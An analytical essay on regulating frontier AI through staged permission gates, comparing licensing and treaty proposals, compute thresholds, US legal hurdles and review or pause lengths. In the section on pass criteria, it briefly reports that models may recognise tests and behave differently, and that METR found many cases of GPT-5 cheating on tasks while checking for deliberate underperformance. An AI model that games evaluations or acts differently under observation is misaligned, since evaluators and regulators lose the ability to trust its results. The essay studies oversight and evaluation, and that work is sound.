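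A lot can happen before a model is released. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

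A regulator could create a clear starting point by defining internal use in terms of what the model is permitted to do. The model might begin in a sealed test environment, then work for a few staff who log all its actions, then get permission to change the company's code, and finally do research on a large scale. Each step would require evidence from the one before, as each increase in a reactor's power does. Inspectors could check the permissions in the company's computer systems, but they would need to be there often. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's.

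### Gates at and after release

A public release resembles the start of operation on an offshore platform. A platform's hazards come mainly from its equipment and crew, but a model's also depend on what millions of users ask it to do, and no test team can try all of those requests beforehand. However, a company that hosts its model can add safeguards, restrict access or shut the model off after release, so it can start with a few thousand users and admit more as the evidence improves.

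None of that works once the company publishes the weights. A reactor operator can still shut the reactor down after first criticality, but a developer can't shut down copies of a model on other people's computers. Testers should therefore assume that users will remove the safeguards, and try to remove them themselves before publication. The regulator could also require several months of hosted use first, so that people had time to find dangerous abilities while the company could still withdraw the model. This would delay researchers who need the weights, and it would achieve little if another developer had already published an equally capable model.

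Updates need a sorting system like the one for modifications at a nuclear site. The company could treat an update as major if it used more than a set amount of extra compute, gave the model new permissions or raised its score on a test of dangerous abilities. Small changes can add up, as they can on an offshore platform, so the company should compare each updated model with the last version the regulator reviewed.

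Before a withdrawn model returned to service, the company would have to show that it had found and fixed the fault, much as FirstEnergy did at Davis-Besse. It can do this only if the authority has described the fault. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* called the concerns behind the June 2026 action against Anthropic undefined. A model also differs from a repaired reactor, because blocking one way around its safeguards doesn't prevent someone from finding another. A fair condition for return would cover a class of attacks and how quickly the company could respond to new ones, without requiring that every attack fail.

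### What others have proposed to gate

Smith divided AI development into acquiring hardware, training and deployment, and suggested that each stage could require a licence. Under this scheme, Microsoft might need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. The government could instead issue a single licence with conditions for every stage.

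*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes introducing an approval requirement in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval before starting. Models would be tested during and after training, and a regulator could later decide whether a high-risk model may be released. A company that refused oversight would lose the right to accumulate the advanced chips it needed. An international agency would compare national regimes and monitor whether companies followed the agreed standards.

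ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences. The first would cover training above 10²⁵ operations, and the second would cover data centres capable of more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. The third would cover applications built on a licensed model, with automatic approval for those that don't significantly increase its capabilities. A data centre running at 10¹⁷ operations per second would take more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the data-centre licence would cover many facilities that could not quickly train a frontier model on their own. That may be deliberate, because a company could combine several of them.

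ControlAI would also ban some capabilities outright, including AI systems that improve other AI systems. If METR's assessment is right, this would prohibit work that Anthropic already does, so the regulator would have to stop an existing activity rather than decide whether to allow a new one.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is mostly a prohibition. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the ban's threshold. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities.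 A permission gate is useful only if an applicant could in principle pass it, so a ban makes sense if no available evidence could show that a more capable model was safe. Scher and colleagues hold a view close to this.

Other schemes borrow from the regulation of aircraft and medicines. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how the US aviation regulator approves an aircraft's design and then separately approves a factory to make copies. Copies of an AI model are identical, so factory approval would add little, and developers change the design so often that design approval might never end. The drug regulator's process moves from laboratory research to human trials and then to monitoring after approval. This fits a gradual release better, although a drug's chemical composition stays the same throughout the trials, while a model may change every few weeks.

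### Deciding what counts as a pass

Inspectors at Vogtle could measure whether cables were 3 feet apart, but there is no comparable agreed standard for deciding whether an AI model is safe enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points to uncertainty about a model's effects after release and to the different ways it can be released. It also notes that some rules require companies to explain why they are going ahead. A regulator could judge whether the explanation was coherent, but it would still have to choose how much risk to accept.

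The first conditions could be ones that don't require a complete theory of AI safety. Inspectors can check whether the weights are encrypted, who has access to them, whether monitoring catches staged misuse, and whether someone can shut the model off within a set time. These conditions are about as clear-cut as the one on Shell's Arctic well. Meeting them doesn't prove that a model is safe, but checking them can stop a model from going ahead without basic protection.

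Another approach is to show that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm. This is becoming difficult because the models pass the tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million. A company that spends billions on training can afford that, and 40 specialists could finish in two working weeks. But if the tasks had to be 32 times longer, each would take a person about six months, and new models would probably arrive before the specialists had finished.

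Test results can also mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. A concrete sample can't do this, although a company can falsify the results, as Chubu Electric did with its earthquake data. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks on OpenAI's GPT-5. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning. This review suggested that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, but revealed many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether anything had made the results misleading, and the answers increased METR's confidence.

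Both checks have limits, because a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour and the checklist relies on the company to answer honestly. METR itself expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. A regulator should therefore give more weight to evidence from real but limited use, which a model is less likely to treat as a test, and to barriers that would hold even if the model were more capable than it seemed.

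### Compute as a trigger

Belfield argues that regulating models by their capabilities would be more direct, but people often discover those capabilities only after training or even after release, so he uses compute instead. A compute threshold also spares small developers. His case depends on progress continuing to come largely from more compute, and he accepts that better algorithms would weaken it.

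The weakness grows over time. Suppose better methods each year halve the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ after four years, well below ControlAI's threshold for a training licence. Lowering the threshold every year would cover such a model, but also many more companies and ordinary research projects.

Chemical regulation handles a similar problem reasonably well. Under COMAH, the tonnage on a site determines whether the operator must send a safety report, but inspectors don't treat 50 tonnes of hydrogen as the line between safe and dangerous. An AI regulator could likewise use compute to decide which developers must submit evidence, then use the evidence to decide what those developers may do. The regulator would also need the power to review a smaller model that scored highly on tests of dangerous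 abilities. It would often learn of such a model late, so this would only partly solve the problem.

### Objections in American law

An American licensing law could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not the weights, which instruct a machine and nobody reads. They also expect courts to protect what people write with a model's help, so a gate on releasing models could count as a restraint on speech before it happens.

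Courts can accept such a restraint if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. The last condition would complicate copying industrial gates. At Tsuruga 2 the owner bore the burden, but an American AI regulator might have to show that a model was dangerous.

A court might not require those safeguards if the law regulates what a model does, regardless of the ideas it expresses. Mark and Scher think many safety tests could fit that description. A rule against giving instructions for a biological weapon is more likely to count as regulating content, so the government would need a compelling reason and a narrow rule. They find some support for such a rule in a 2010 case, in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training for designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflict,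 without proof that an attack was imminent. The argument is stronger for weapons than for loss of control over AI, which a court might consider too speculative.

Restrictions on publishing research would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher think the government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal court blocked a magazine article said to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The proposed treaty's research restrictions would therefore face more legal risk in the United States than a gate on releasing weights.

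The other obstacle is administrative law. Since a 2022 Supreme Court decision on power plant emissions, agencies have needed clear authority from Congress to settle questions of major economic importance, and Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has that authority over frontier AI. Even with a new law, making a detailed rule is slow. White House review of a draft can take up to 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60 days but can take 180 for a complex rule, and review of the final version can take another 90. With a 60-day comment period, these steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer comments.

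Congress could shorten or waive these steps. It could also set the procedure in law and let the regulator write the technical criteria into each company's licence, as ONR does when it agrees criteria for a particular site. Mark and Scher cite a Minnesota ruling that criteria for a single site were not a general rule, though it concerned state law and wouldn't bind a federal court. Criteria written for one company can be quicker to update, but outsiders get less chance to comment, and competitors may suspect favouritism.

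### Rival countries

A country that delays its own developers may let those in another country overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Nuclear regulators rarely face this problem, since starting a reactor in France doesn't make a delayed British reactor more dangerous.

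The strength of the objection depends on what the gate stops. If a company may keep developing its next model while the regulator reviews the current one, the review delays sales but uses up little of the company's technical lead. If the gate stops training, two 90-day pauses would use up nearly all of a six-month lead over a rival that never paused. Security requirements might protect the lead by making it harder for a rival to steal the model's weights instead of training its own.

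Longer pauses would need an international agreement that countries could verify. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic likewise thinks a slowdown among companies would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed.

The proposals by Belfield and by Scher and colleagues both rely on the small number of firms that make advanced chips. Governments could track the chips, inspect the places that house them, and refuse to supply countries that wouldn't join. This seems feasible for very large data centres, but a refusal to supply chips has less effect on a country that can make its own. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't yet exist.

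### Reviewing one model or pausing its successor

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and count a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. Over a wait of *t* months, the length would grow by a factor of:

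2^(t/3.6)

| Wait | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.13 | 1.09 times |
| 30 days | 0.27 | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | 0.82 | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 18 months | 5 | 32 times |

The 2025 executive order limits American reactor reviews to eighteen months. That is reasonable for a reactor, because the design will still be useful when the review ends. A regulator's findings about an AI model would also remain valid, because the model under review doesn't change. But if other development continued, the newest models could by then do tasks 32 times as long. The company would have little reason to release the reviewed model, and might be using a much more capable successor that nobody outside the company had examined.

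The regulator therefore has to review each model within weeks. It can do so only if it starts during training and already knows the company's systems, as Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) staff knew the Darlington nuclear plant.

These figures are less certain than they look in the table. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If the 3.6-month doubling time is also accurate to within 10 percent, the growth over 18 months is between about 23 and 47 times.

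A task that is 32 times longer is not necessarily 32 times harder, and a model that can complete it is not necessarily 32 times more dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

The trend may also apply mainly to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared projections based on METR's measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. It also found that OpenAI's figure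 grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October. These findings are a good reason not to treat the table as a forecast of how much office work AI can do. But even if the true doubling time were twice as long, an 18-month review interval would span a 5.7-fold increase, so the case for a short interval would remain.

Pausing the successor is different because it can slow the trend itself. Suppose that a company produces a new model every six months and makes no progress on the next one during a wait of *w* months. The doubling time would become:

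3.6 × (6 + w)/6

A 90-day wait would lengthen the doubling time to about 5.4 months and cut growth over 18 months from 32-fold to about 10-fold. A 14-day wait would lengthen it to only 3.9 months and cut growth to about 25-fold. Either effect would be smaller in practice because researchers could keep working with the previous model, and smaller still across the industry if competitors didn't wait.

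Anthropic has chosen a 14-day wait for its own new frontier models, much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for the industry. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he says the company may lengthen the wait. Anthropic also postponed the start of its next training run by at least six weeks, to January, and said the delay let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

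Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines a company needing six more generations of models once AI can fully improve itself, in which case six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks. His criticism is fair if the aim is to give society time to adapt, but Amodei describes the wait as a small first experiment. Two weeks might be enough for testers to find an obvious fault before the model starts helping to build the next one. The six-week postponement shows that a company can do useful safety work during a longer delay.
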